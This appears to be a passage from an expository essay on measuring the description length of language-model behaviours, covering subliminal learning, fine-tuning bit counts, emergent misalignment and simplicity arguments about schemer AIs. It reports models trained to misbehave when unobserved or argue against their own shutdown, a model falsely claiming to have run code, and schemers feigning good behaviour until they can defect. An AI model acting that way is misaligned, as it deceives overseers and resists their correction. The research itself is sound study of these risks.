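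Simple arithmetic suggests that facts take up more of the space than skills do. A short rule, like the one for addition in the previous section, takes up almost none of a file of 28 billion bits, while 560 million facts would fill it at an assumed 50 bits each. The loss of rare definitions also suggests that facts take up more space. *Beyond Variance* (2026) found that ordinary low-rank compression cut accuracy on two tests of knowledge by about 11 points (from 62.3% to 51.5% on one of them). On a reasoning test, it scored only about 4 points below a method designed to preserve knowledge.

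The file holds more than facts. The drop on AIME shows that skills also need precision, although a model may fail long problems because small errors add up and not because it has lost a stored skill. A file of rounded weights also contains many unnecessary bits, since the requential code described models trained on 20 tokens per weight in about 1 bit per weight. None of these studies measures how much of a file is facts, skills or unnecessary bits. A difference in size between two large models therefore most plausibly comes from differences in the facts they store or in how well the codec suits them, and neither has much to do with how simple their reasoning is.

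### Traits that pass through unrelated data

After distillation, a test on narrow data can miss what the student has gained, just as compression tests can miss what a model has lost. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) that gave subliminal learning its name. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student on these numbers, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered "cat", and it also wrote things like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the same procedure also passes on misaligned and unsafe behaviour.

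Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Let Δ be the teacher's small change from those weights, and let J be the matrix that converts any small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs on the number sequences. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is the same multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the data are about, and it moves towards it if their outputs on the number sequences differ at all. If the teacher and student start from different weights, their matrices differ and the dot product could be positive or negative. *Sustained Gradient Alignment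 Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that this theory covers only a single step from the shared weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used Pythia models with 160 million weights to test whether a teacher and student need the same starting weights for the teacher's bias to pass to the student. They trained students on numbers generated by a teacher biased toward an animal, then counted how often a student became more likely to name that animal than every student in a control group. When teacher and student came from the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median rise in probability of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two had started from different weights and read their training text in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. The same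 starting weights are therefore not strictly necessary, but most of the effect in this experiment depended on a close relationship between the two models.

Some of the signal was also less hidden than it seems. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models. In a second experiment, students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, and related models had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities included the probabilities of animal names, and removing the names from training cut the transfer sharply.

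A student can thus resemble its teacher in ways that the training data don't show. The shared starting weights matter as much to a description length as the numbers do, because a receiver without those weights would recover little or none of the preference from the same message.

### A stricter test gives a larger size

If we add a requirement to the test that a compressed file has to pass, some files that used to pass may fail, but no new files will pass. The smallest passing file will therefore stay the same size or get larger.

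For the reasoning model above, the 3-bit version passes if the test is to stay within one point of the original on school arithmetic. If the model must also stay within one point on competition mathematics, the smallest GPTQ version that passes has 4 bits per weight. If its answers on competition mathematics must also be no more than 10% longer than the original's, the 4-bit version fails too, and only the 16-bit original passes of the three. If the test were instead that every output must be identical, lossless coding of the original would still pass, at the 10 to 12 bits per weight given in the second section.

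## The number of bits needed to add a behaviour to an existing model

A single behaviour hardly changes the compressed size of a whole language model, because stored facts take up much more of the file. To measure the behaviour on its own, Alice and Bob can agree that Bob already has the model and count only the bits Alice sends to add the behaviour. This count is a conditional description length, the number of bits needed to describe something to a receiver who already has something else. Bob usually has a pretrained model, which has learned to predict ordinary text but has not been trained further to answer questions or follow instructions.

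The two lengths can differ a lot. The Gettysburg Address is about 1,450 characters, or 11,600 bits at 8 bits each. If Bob's model has memorised the speech, Alice can get it with a request that takes a few dozen bits. Her message is short because the speech is easy to find in the model, not because the speech is simple.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give a definition that researchers can apply to real models. A task consists of a distribution over inputs, such as school mathematics problems, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ. In the conditional version, the program may also read the weights θ of a pretrained model:

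C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P, given θ, is at least δ }

The target performance δ serves the same purpose as the loss tolerance in earlier sections. Kolmogorov complexity is the special case of task complexity for a task with no input and one correct output, so task complexity is also uncomputable. The length of any program that reaches δ is an upper bound on task complexity.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the definition to restate the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a language model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly brings it to the surface. Their version is that many tasks with no short program of their own can be solved by a short program that uses a pretrained model. They can measure only how short the programs that use a model are, because nobody knows how to look for the shortest program that solves school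 mathematics problems without one.

### Prompts, training examples and adapters as codes

Alice can add a behaviour in three ways, and each has its own bit count.

Alice can send Bob a prompt, such as two solved problems, to put in front of every question. She compresses it with the model's own predictions, so a predictable prompt takes very few bits.

Alice can also send training examples for Bob to fine-tune the model on, which means continuing its training on new data. She compresses each batch with the model before Bob trains on that batch, much as in the prequential code.

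The third option is an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count 16 bits for each number in A and B. Even at rank 1, a standard adapter for Llama 3 8B has about three million numbers, or about 48 million bits. They also tried a variant that learns the rank and the number of bits per number that each layer needs.

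All three programs include the Python script that runs them, which takes 2,080 to 8,376 bits depending on the method. Software libraries count as part of the machine, so they add no bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that one could abuse this rule by hiding a whole program in a library, just as a codec's decompressor could contain a hidden copy of the network.

### What short programs achieve

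The tests used three pretrained models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and two versions of Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. Without help, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The table gives some of the shortest programs found.

| Pretrained model | Task | Program length (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | 4,358 | 72.2% |
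| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | School mathematics | about 5 million | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3-7B | Following formatting rules | about 25 million | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 | School mathematics | about 50 billion | 58.4%, its best |

Most of the bits in the first row are probably not about mathematics. If the program uses a prompt method, as most of the shortest good programs do, the script alone takes 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt takes about 650, the size of 80 characters of plain text. For a program this short, the choice of programming language affects the length as much as the task does. A language with a built-in command for putting a prompt in front of the question could make the program several times shorter.

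Prompts mostly gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length and adapters among the longest. The last few points of accuracy required many more bits. For Olmo3-32B, six more points took about 275 times as many bits, and for SmolLM3, the best score required sending a complete new set of weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried sending a few training examples with numbers that set how strongly each example changes each layer. This combination didn't produce better programs, and they can't tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the combination was a poor idea.

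Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can greatly reduce the number of bits needed. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics, whereas for the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits added almost nothing. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. The developers of both models had included training problems for these tests in post-training, which could explain part of the drop in program length. Either way, information that Alice would have had to send is now in Bob's copy of the model. School mathematics is no simpler than before, so a conditional description length measures a behaviour only relative to a particular model.

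### Weight differences and numbers of trained parameters

An obvious way to measure what fine-tuning added is to subtract the old weights from the new ones and compress the difference. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compressed it to about 1 bit per weight with little loss, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information.

At 1 bit per weight, the compressed difference between the original and fine-tuned SmolLM3 would take 3 billion bits. The largest training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used takes only about 30 million bits, and a receiver who has the original model could repeat the fine-tuning from it. The compressed difference would therefore be about a hundred times longer than a message that produces exactly the same weights. This is because training spreads what the model learns from a few examples over billions of weights, and the compressed difference encodes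 each small change as if it were new information.

Older work counted trained numbers instead of bits. It used the random subspace method from the second section, but started from a pretrained model instead of random weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest count of trained numbers that reaches a target performance. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, needed only 200 trained numbers to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. At 16 bits each, that is 3,200 bits plus a random seed. The paper also found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension and that larger models tend to have a lower one.

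In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), a tiny pretrained language model learned to classify film reviews using a random subspace with 0.4 to 0.6% as many dimensions as the weights it replaced. Small networks trained from scratch on other tasks needed 14 to 32%. The study tested only one language model, on one task. For large models, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses the size of a LoRA adapter instead of a random subspace.

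The most extreme result so far is in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). Its adapter uses the main directions of each weight matrix, which Bob can compute from the weights he has, and random matrices, which he can regenerate from a seed. Alice sends only the numbers that determine how to combine them. With 13 such numbers, or 208 bits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and with 120 it reached 95%. The gain depends on the baseline. A second experiment in the paper uses another group's measurement of 88.2% for the same model without the adapter, and against that baseline the 13 numbers add less than four points. The model had also already been post-trained, so the result is consistent with the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for post-trained models.

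Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues got these results only with reinforcement learning. When they trained the model to imitate written solutions, 120 numbers brought it to just 84%, and matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. They argue that imitation forces the model to store details of the solutions that are irrelevant to getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and the only new information is whether each was correct. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, this comes to at most 90,000 bits, not counting the problems themselves. The number of bits needed to add a behaviour therefore depends on the training method as well as the behaviour.

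### Telling an existing ability from a new one

If a behaviour is already in the model, a small addition should be enough to bring it out, whereas teaching a new one should take more. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model that never shows an ability may either have it or lack it. Their excess description length (the bits needed to encode the training labels during fine-tuning, minus the bits the final model would need for new ones) is meant to distinguish these cases. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that sometimes a single example is enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained weights instead. Fine-tuning 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half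 of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues turned this idea into a test for unwanted behaviours. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. One left out warnings about obvious dangers, for example, and another argued against its own shutdown. Ten standard attacks, which try to trick a model into revealing such behaviour, got the same results from these models as from harmless controls.

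Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 450 open examples of the behaviour, but let only a random fraction of the weights change. When that fraction was 5%, the models with a hidden behaviour learned to show it everywhere, and faster than their controls. No model learned anything when too few weights could change, and both kinds learned the behaviour when all of them could. The method also works on behaviours that nobody planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, and training 5% of an adapter on this behaviour gave 64% of the score that training the whole adapter did. The figure was 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which other researchers had never found the model doing in an extensive search.

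The fractions are not description lengths, since five per cent of a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3 8B is 150,000 numbers, or 2.4 million bits, and the 450 examples would probably take fewer bits. Kane and colleagues compare how easily two models pick up the same behaviour under the same limit, which avoids much of the trouble with codecs. One of the five behaviours, leaving a list of tasks unfinished, was hard for every model to learn at 5%, including the one trained to do it. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

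### Narrow and general misalignment

These experiments measure how many bits it takes to add one behaviour. It is harder to determine which of two behaviours training will add when both fit the examples, and whether it will be the one with the shorter description. Work on emergent misalignment comes closest to comparing two such behaviours.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

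Examples of bad medical advice fit two rules, "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about medicine". In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why fine-tuning leads models to learn the more general rule. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, with no other training pressure, and it gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

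The model learned the narrow rule when training penalised the KL divergence between its answers and the original model's on subjects other than medicine. With a strong enough penalty, it gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A weaker penalty only hid the general misalignment, which came back when the trained weights were scaled up. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and at one bad example to twelve good ones, it was no longer generally misaligned but gave almost no bad medical advice either.

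They trained a narrow and a general version in each of three forms: a single vector added to the model's activations, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at the middle layer of a model with 48 layers. Then they compared each pair in three ways:

- They multiplied the trained weights by various factors and measured the loss on bad medical advice at each size. The narrow version usually needed a larger weight norm to reach its lowest loss, and even there its loss was higher.
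- They mixed the trained weights x with random noise y at right angles to them, as √(1−ε²)·x + ε·y. At every noise level ε, the narrow version's loss rose more.
- They removed the penalty from the narrow version and continued training. It turned into the general one.

The ordering was the same in all three forms. In 2026 Soligo and colleagues made the argument again in a conference paper.

### Whether the comparison measures description length

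These numbers are not counts of bits. The two versions in each pair have the same layout, so they take up the same space in a file. Turner and colleagues also did not look for the smallest rank at which each version can exist.

Their noise test does come close to a code length. Suppose Alice sends an adapter with d numbers by the bits-back method, and each number can take noise of typical size s before the loss rises too much. If she also chooses the width of the shared bell curve to suit the adapter, the message takes about

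(d/2) · log₂(1 + ‖x‖² / (d·s²)) bits

where ‖x‖ is the norm of the adapter. Only the ratio of noise to norm matters, and that ratio is about ε. Take a vector of 5,000 numbers. If the general version tolerates noise half as large as itself and the narrow version only three tenths, the messages take about 5,800 and 9,000 bits. These values of ε are invented, but a proper measurement would need little more than the noise curves that Turner and colleagues already have, read off at the same loss. Their other result, the smaller norm, wouldn't matter for this code, because Alice can adjust the bell curve to any norm for a few bits. It would matter if she had to fix the width in advance.

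A different code could give a different answer. Written as a prompt, "give subtly harmful advice" is a few words shorter than the same instruction limited to medicine, a difference of perhaps a few dozen bits in a program of several thousand bits. One commenter on the work similarly argued that internalising a two-sentence instruction should be easier than learning a conditional rule, because GPT-4o had written the bad advice in response to a short request for subtle harm.

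The results from training examples are less clear. Turner and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter repeatedly on about four different examples and got a narrowly misaligned model, while five examples sometimes gave a broadly misaligned one. Four medical answers take very few bits to encode, but the narrow model gave bad advice much less often and in some cases wrote all its misaligned answers in Mandarin.

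A code whose length depends on how much the model's behaviour changes might even reverse the order. The KL divergence from the original model's answers was about twice as large for the general version as for the narrow one, on both medical and general questions. The requential code uses more bits when the teacher and student diverge more, so it would start with more bits per answer for the general version. The total would depend on how quickly the student learned.

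The ranking also depends on which data Alice has to send. Both loss comparisons use only bad medical advice, which the general version fits better. The general version would predict ordinary answers on other subjects badly, so if the data included enough of them, the narrow version could give the shorter total message. The KL penalty acts like adding such answers to the data.

### Rival explanations

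Training may produce the general version because it fits the data better, whatever its length. In the discussion of the work, one commenter proposed that a narrow model fits less well because it has to decide whether each question is medical, which can be unclear. A pain in the jaw, for example, could be medical or dental. If the model is only 95% sure, it gives the bad answer a slightly lower probability, which adds about 0.07 bits to the loss. If it misjudges one question in a hundred and makes the bad answer a thousand times less likely there, that adds another 0.1 bits on average. Over 6,000 examples the two come to about 1,000 bits, so the general version would have the shorter two-part code even if its weights took several hundred bits more. Another commenter doubted that models misjudge medical questions so often. If the proposal is right, a narrow model should be less confident in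 its bad advice the less medical a question seems, which anyone with the two models could check.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for solutions that were less broadly misaligned but fitted the training data as well. They found no strong ones. This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' conclusion that the narrow rule fits worse, at least among the solutions ordinary training can reach.

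A second explanation is that the model already has a character it can switch to. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) identified internal features associated with misaligned characters and could steer the behaviour with them. Nadaf looked for such a structure before any fine-tuning by having Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same text after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious, then recording how its activations differed. The differences lay in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model before fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

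This would explain why the conditional description is short, since the fine-tuning only has to strengthen something the model already has. But blocking the directions also removed the bad advice the model had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that one can separate the general behaviour from the narrow one.

Nadaf also found that the loss rises quadratically along these directions, about seven times as steeply as along random ones. One might instead expect it to be flat if training drifts towards misalignment because nothing holds the weights in place. By the volume argument of the fifth section, seven times the steepness means specifying a weight 2.6 times as finely, which takes 1.4 more bits per direction. For the eight directions that Nadaf measured, this adds roughly 11 bits at most, far too few to decide between two solutions.

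Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is a single general behaviour to describe. They ran 822 prompts through the original model and measured how far its internal state on each one was from its average state on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Fine-tuning on the same content led to about half as many misaligned answers, on average, when they wrote it as code instead of advice.

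They also extracted the direction in which fine-tuning had moved each model's activations. For one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. On this account, the "general version" described by Turner and colleagues would be a different behaviour for each dataset rather than one compact rule that every bad dataset switches on. Its length would therefore need to be measured separately for each dataset.

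### Replications and the choice of test

Emergent misalignment has held up in many models, but some related findings have not. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it with risky financial advice and at first found that 40 examples of good advice were enough to undo it. Those examples would have been a very short description of the change needed to reverse the misalignment. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they matched the lengths. They also found that the sudden turn in the adapter's weights that Turner and colleagues had reported did not consistently coincide with the change in behaviour.

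Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast in judged answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the same code in an educational setting did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the original pattern. The rates are low, and all the measurements come from one model. The evidence for the KL penalty is stronger. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to stop unwanted behaviour from spreading. A simple KL penalty beat the more elaborate methods, though every method lost some of the ability the fine-tuning was meant to add.

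Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide that an answer is misaligned. Most ask another language model to score answers from 0 to 100 and count those below 30 as misaligned. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate depended largely on how often it picked one of them. In the study by Li and colleagues, the judge's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.6. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rates for the same answers shift substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that the usual test doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. In a conditional description length, this test decides which programs count, so two groups with different judges could find different shortest programs for what they call the same behaviour in the same model, even if both searches were perfect.

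## Whether compressed size could compare two learned goals

A few questions about subjects other than medicine are enough to tell a narrowly misaligned model from a generally misaligned one. But the argument that first made AI safety researchers care about simplicity concerns two models that nobody can tell apart during training. One behaves well because it wants what its developers want. The other is a schemer, which behaves well only because this will help it pursue some other goal later. Both get the same training score, so the score can't determine which one training produces. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argues that a difference in simplicity might determine it.

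### The argument from simple goals

Hubinger starts with the example of an image classifier trained on pictures in which one kind of shape is always blue and another always red. The network can classify every training picture correctly by either colour or shape. Swapping the colours after training shows which rule it learned, and according to Hubinger it is always colour. He wants to know which goal a network would similarly learn when training could produce more than one.

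He divides a capable model into a world model, which holds what it knows, a planner, which finds actions that serve a goal, and the goal itself. Demanding enough training forces every successful model to have much the same knowledge and planning ability, so the lengths of their descriptions differ only in the part for the goal. He then compares the simplest goal that each of three kinds of model could have:

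- A model with the developers' goal built in needs a full description of that goal.
- A model that looks up what the developers want needs a description that picks out the right thing in its world model. A duckling does this badly when it takes the first thing it sees for its mother.
- A schemer needs only some goal that reaches far into the future, such as collecting gold coins. It works out for itself that it should behave well for now.

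A more complicated training objective lengthens the description of both kinds of well-meaning model but not the schemer's. Hubinger therefore expects the schemer to have the shortest description once the objective is complicated enough. A listener objected that a schemer also has to model its trainers. Hubinger replied that this takes more computation but not a longer description, because the model can work out what the trainers want each time it runs. He accepts that the extra computation counts against schemers. But he doesn't expect this to help much, since the smallest networks that fit their training data tend to do badly on new data.

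Hubinger doesn't know how many bits separate the models. If training favours schemers by 10 bits, he thinks a modest measure such as combining several models might reverse the preference. If it favours them by 10,000 bits, developers may have to redesign training completely.

### How much simpler a schemer's goal could be

Carlsmith separates two meanings of simplicity that people tend to mix in such arguments. Rewriting simplicity is the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Parameter simplicity is the number of weights the network uses for the algorithm. He mostly works with parameter simplicity, because it doesn't depend on a choice of language and because it is clear why training would favor using fewer weights for a goal, since the spare weights can do something else that raises the score.

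He then estimates how many weights a schemer could save. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, honesty takes up at most about a million weights. A schemer with a goal that fits in a single weight would save about a millionth of the model by leaving honesty out.

But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, since it has to understand what its trainers are looking for. Its goal only needs to point to a concept that the model already has, and it isn't obvious why pointing to a complicated concept should take more weights than pointing to a simple one. It might if the model keeps its concepts in something like a numbered list, with the simple ones near the top. In Carlsmith's illustration, the developers' goal is at position 12,634 and reward is at 35,364. If a goal suitable for a schemer is among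 the first 100, its position takes at most 7 bits to write, compared with 14 for the developers' goal and 16 for reward. Even if the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, an efficient list needs no more than 50 bits on average to identify one. At one weight per bit, the saving is at most one twenty-billionth of the model.

Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how simplicity influences training. If a simple goal helps only by freeing weights for other uses, fifty weights in a trillion can hardly affect the score. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to mean instead that training picks each model with a probability that depends on its simplicity. If this probability halves with every extra bit, as under the prior in a compression bound, a 10-bit gap means odds of about 1,000 to 1, and a 50-bit gap means odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. Carlsmith doesn't take this second account for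 granted, and the size estimate alone can't show which account is right.

Carlsmith also points out that a schemer has to reason about when to behave and when to defect, which may take weights of its own. A very strong preference for simple goals would also have an odd consequence. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training should produce models with that goal even if everything in the training environment concerned gold coins. One could reply that goals which matter during training are easier for the model to adopt, but this would also favour the developers' goal and reward. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small.

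### Do such arguments apply to neural networks?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), published on the AI Optimists blog, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope mainly attack a related argument, which counts goals instead of measuring them. According to that argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many goals could motivate scheming and few could motivate honest good behaviour. Belrose and Pope parody it with addition. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits, and a network can learn to add from 992 of them. Almost every function that gets those 992 sums right gets nearly all the others wrong. By the same reasoning, the network should fail on new sums, yet trained networks generalize.

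Belrose and Pope also object to the version of the argument that relies on simplicity. If "simple" means having a short description in a code that gives likely hypotheses short codewords, then it just means "likely", and intuitions about which goals seem simple are not evidence about what training will produce. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the more general point that every predictor corresponds to some description-length function and so can be seen as having some bias towards simplicity. Carlsmith calls this sense trivial simplicity and sets it aside for the same reason. An argument about schemers needs a measure of simplicity that can be applied without first knowing what training tends to produce.

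Belrose and Pope think that the biases of neural networks make scheming unlikely. Deep networks behave much like collections of shallower ones, which would do poorly at long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The depth argument is weaker now that models reason in writing, since a model can spread a long chain of steps over many passes through the network.

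Replies under their post argue that one should count programs or weight settings, not functions. Among all strings of 100 bits, 2⁸⁰ begin with a given 20-bit program and only 2⁷⁰ begin with a given 30-bit one, because a shorter program leaves more bits free. Counting strings therefore favours the shorter program by about 1,000 to 1. On this view, the counting argument is the same as the simplicity argument, and it predicts that networks will learn to add because the rule for addition is short, so the parody fails.

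In a second parody, Belrose and Pope apply the simplicity argument to overfitting. A network that overfits can do something trivial outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer, so it should be simpler than one that generalizes. But such a network must both fit the training examples and recognise whether an input is one of them, which would usually take more bits than the general rule alone.

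The replies preserve the form of the argument but don't supply any numbers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) explains the difficulty with Joseph Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle. The probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than the triangle's sides is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. The probability that a random goal is friendly likewise depends on how one describes goals. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any description that didn't deliberately favour them. The answer was that this objection is itself a counting argument, because it counts ways of describing goals.

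### A goal inside a compressed file

Compression offers a nontrivial measure of simplicity because we can choose the code in advance. Suppose Alice has two versions of a seven-billion-weight model, trained towards different goals, and rounds both to 2 bits per weight. Each file takes 14 billion bits. If one goal takes 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of plain text, it makes up one part in 14 million of its file. A 10-bit difference between the goals is one part in 1.4 billion.

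No one can measure the size of a compressed model precisely enough to compare two learned goals. Below 4 bits per weight, each bit that rounding removed from the weights of Llama 2 7B roughly quadrupled the extra loss. At that rate, raising the loss tolerance by 1% saves 0.007 bits per weight, or 50 million bits in total, which is 50,000 times the length of the goal. To keep this error below 10 bits, Alice would have to match the two models' loss tolerances to about two parts in a billion. Training a second copy towards the same goal with a different random seed would also change the size.

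If the two compressed files are the same size, the simplicity argument is unaffected, because either goal could still be 10 bits simpler than the other. If one file is a million bits smaller, the difference is very unlikely to come from the goals.

### Subtracting one upper bound from another

Even a perfectly reproducible measurement would leave a logical problem. Suppose the shortest description of goal A takes 400 bits and that of goal B takes 600, and Alice's codec stores A in 5,000 bits and B in 4,000. Both of her figures are valid upper bounds. Subtracting them suggests that B is 1,000 bits shorter, when it is really 200 bits longer. In general,

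U_A − U_B = (K_A − K_B) + (s_A − s_B)

where U is the size that the codec achieves, K is the length of the shortest description, and s is the slack, the number of bits by which the codec misses that length. Alice can measure only the left-hand side. The difference between the slacks can be positive or negative and as large as the codec is bad, so the difference between two upper bounds doesn't limit the true difference in either direction.

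To prove that learned goal A has a smaller compressed size than goal B, a researcher would need an upper bound on A's size that is below a lower bound on B's. Lower bounds exist for models that have memorized random sequences, but the goals people would want to study aren't random in that way.

Alice can also restrict the code to a set of descriptions small enough to search completely, such as short prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, she can try every one-token prompt in an afternoon. There are 2.5 billion two-token prompts and 125 trillion three-token prompts, so the search soon becomes impractical. A successful search gives the exact length of the shortest prompt, but few goals can be expressed in two tokens, and the result applies only to prompts.

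The comparison could still work if the slack is about the same for both goals and cancels out, but nothing guarantees this. Switching from rounded weights to the requential code reversed the ranking of small and large models, so slack can depend heavily on what one compresses.

### Goals that agree on the training data

A compressor usually tests the smaller model by its loss on data like the training data. If goals A and B lead to the same answers on all of those inputs, a model with either goal passes. Compressing Hubinger's shape detector could then produce a colour detector without anyone noticing.

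A perfect compressor would produce identical files for the two models, whatever their goals, so file size could not be used to compare those goals. For each model, it would search all networks that fit the training data and return the shortest. If an ordinary compressor produces files of different sizes, the difference reflects where its search started and where it got stuck.

The test therefore has to include inputs where the two goals lead to different answers. For the shape detector, these are pictures with swapped colours, and for a schemer, they are situations in which it believes it can successfully act against its developers. *Clarifying the Role of the Behavioral Selection Model* stresses that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. Hubinger expects staged situations of this kind to catch some early schemers, but to stop working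 once models get good at recognising them. Alice can't run the test on a schemer that recognises every staged situation.

Requiring the compressed network to agree more closely with the original on ordinary inputs may help. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that a preference can leave traces in outputs that seem unrelated to it. A compressor that has to match the original's probabilities very closely, and not only its answers, would therefore have less room to replace one goal with another. But the file would also have to preserve more of everything else, which would make it larger and a gap of 10 bits even harder to find.

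### Why behaviour does not identify the goal

Suppose that Alice solves this problem and her compressed model behaves exactly like the original on every possible input. Its size is then an upper bound on the complexity of the model's policy, the complete rule that assigns an action to each situation. It still doesn't tell her what the goal is, since, as the first section explained, many pairs of a planner and a reward function lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that can produce any policy π at all:

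- a planner that ignores rewards and always follows π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

Each of these pairs takes only a few more bits to describe than π. No pair can be much shorter than π, because running the planner on the reward function produces π. All three are therefore about as short as a description can be, so looking for the shortest explanation of the behaviour gives no reason to prefer the real goal to any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for people, the explanation we would call reasonable is a good deal longer, because it has to specify all of a person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts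 the price they would pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

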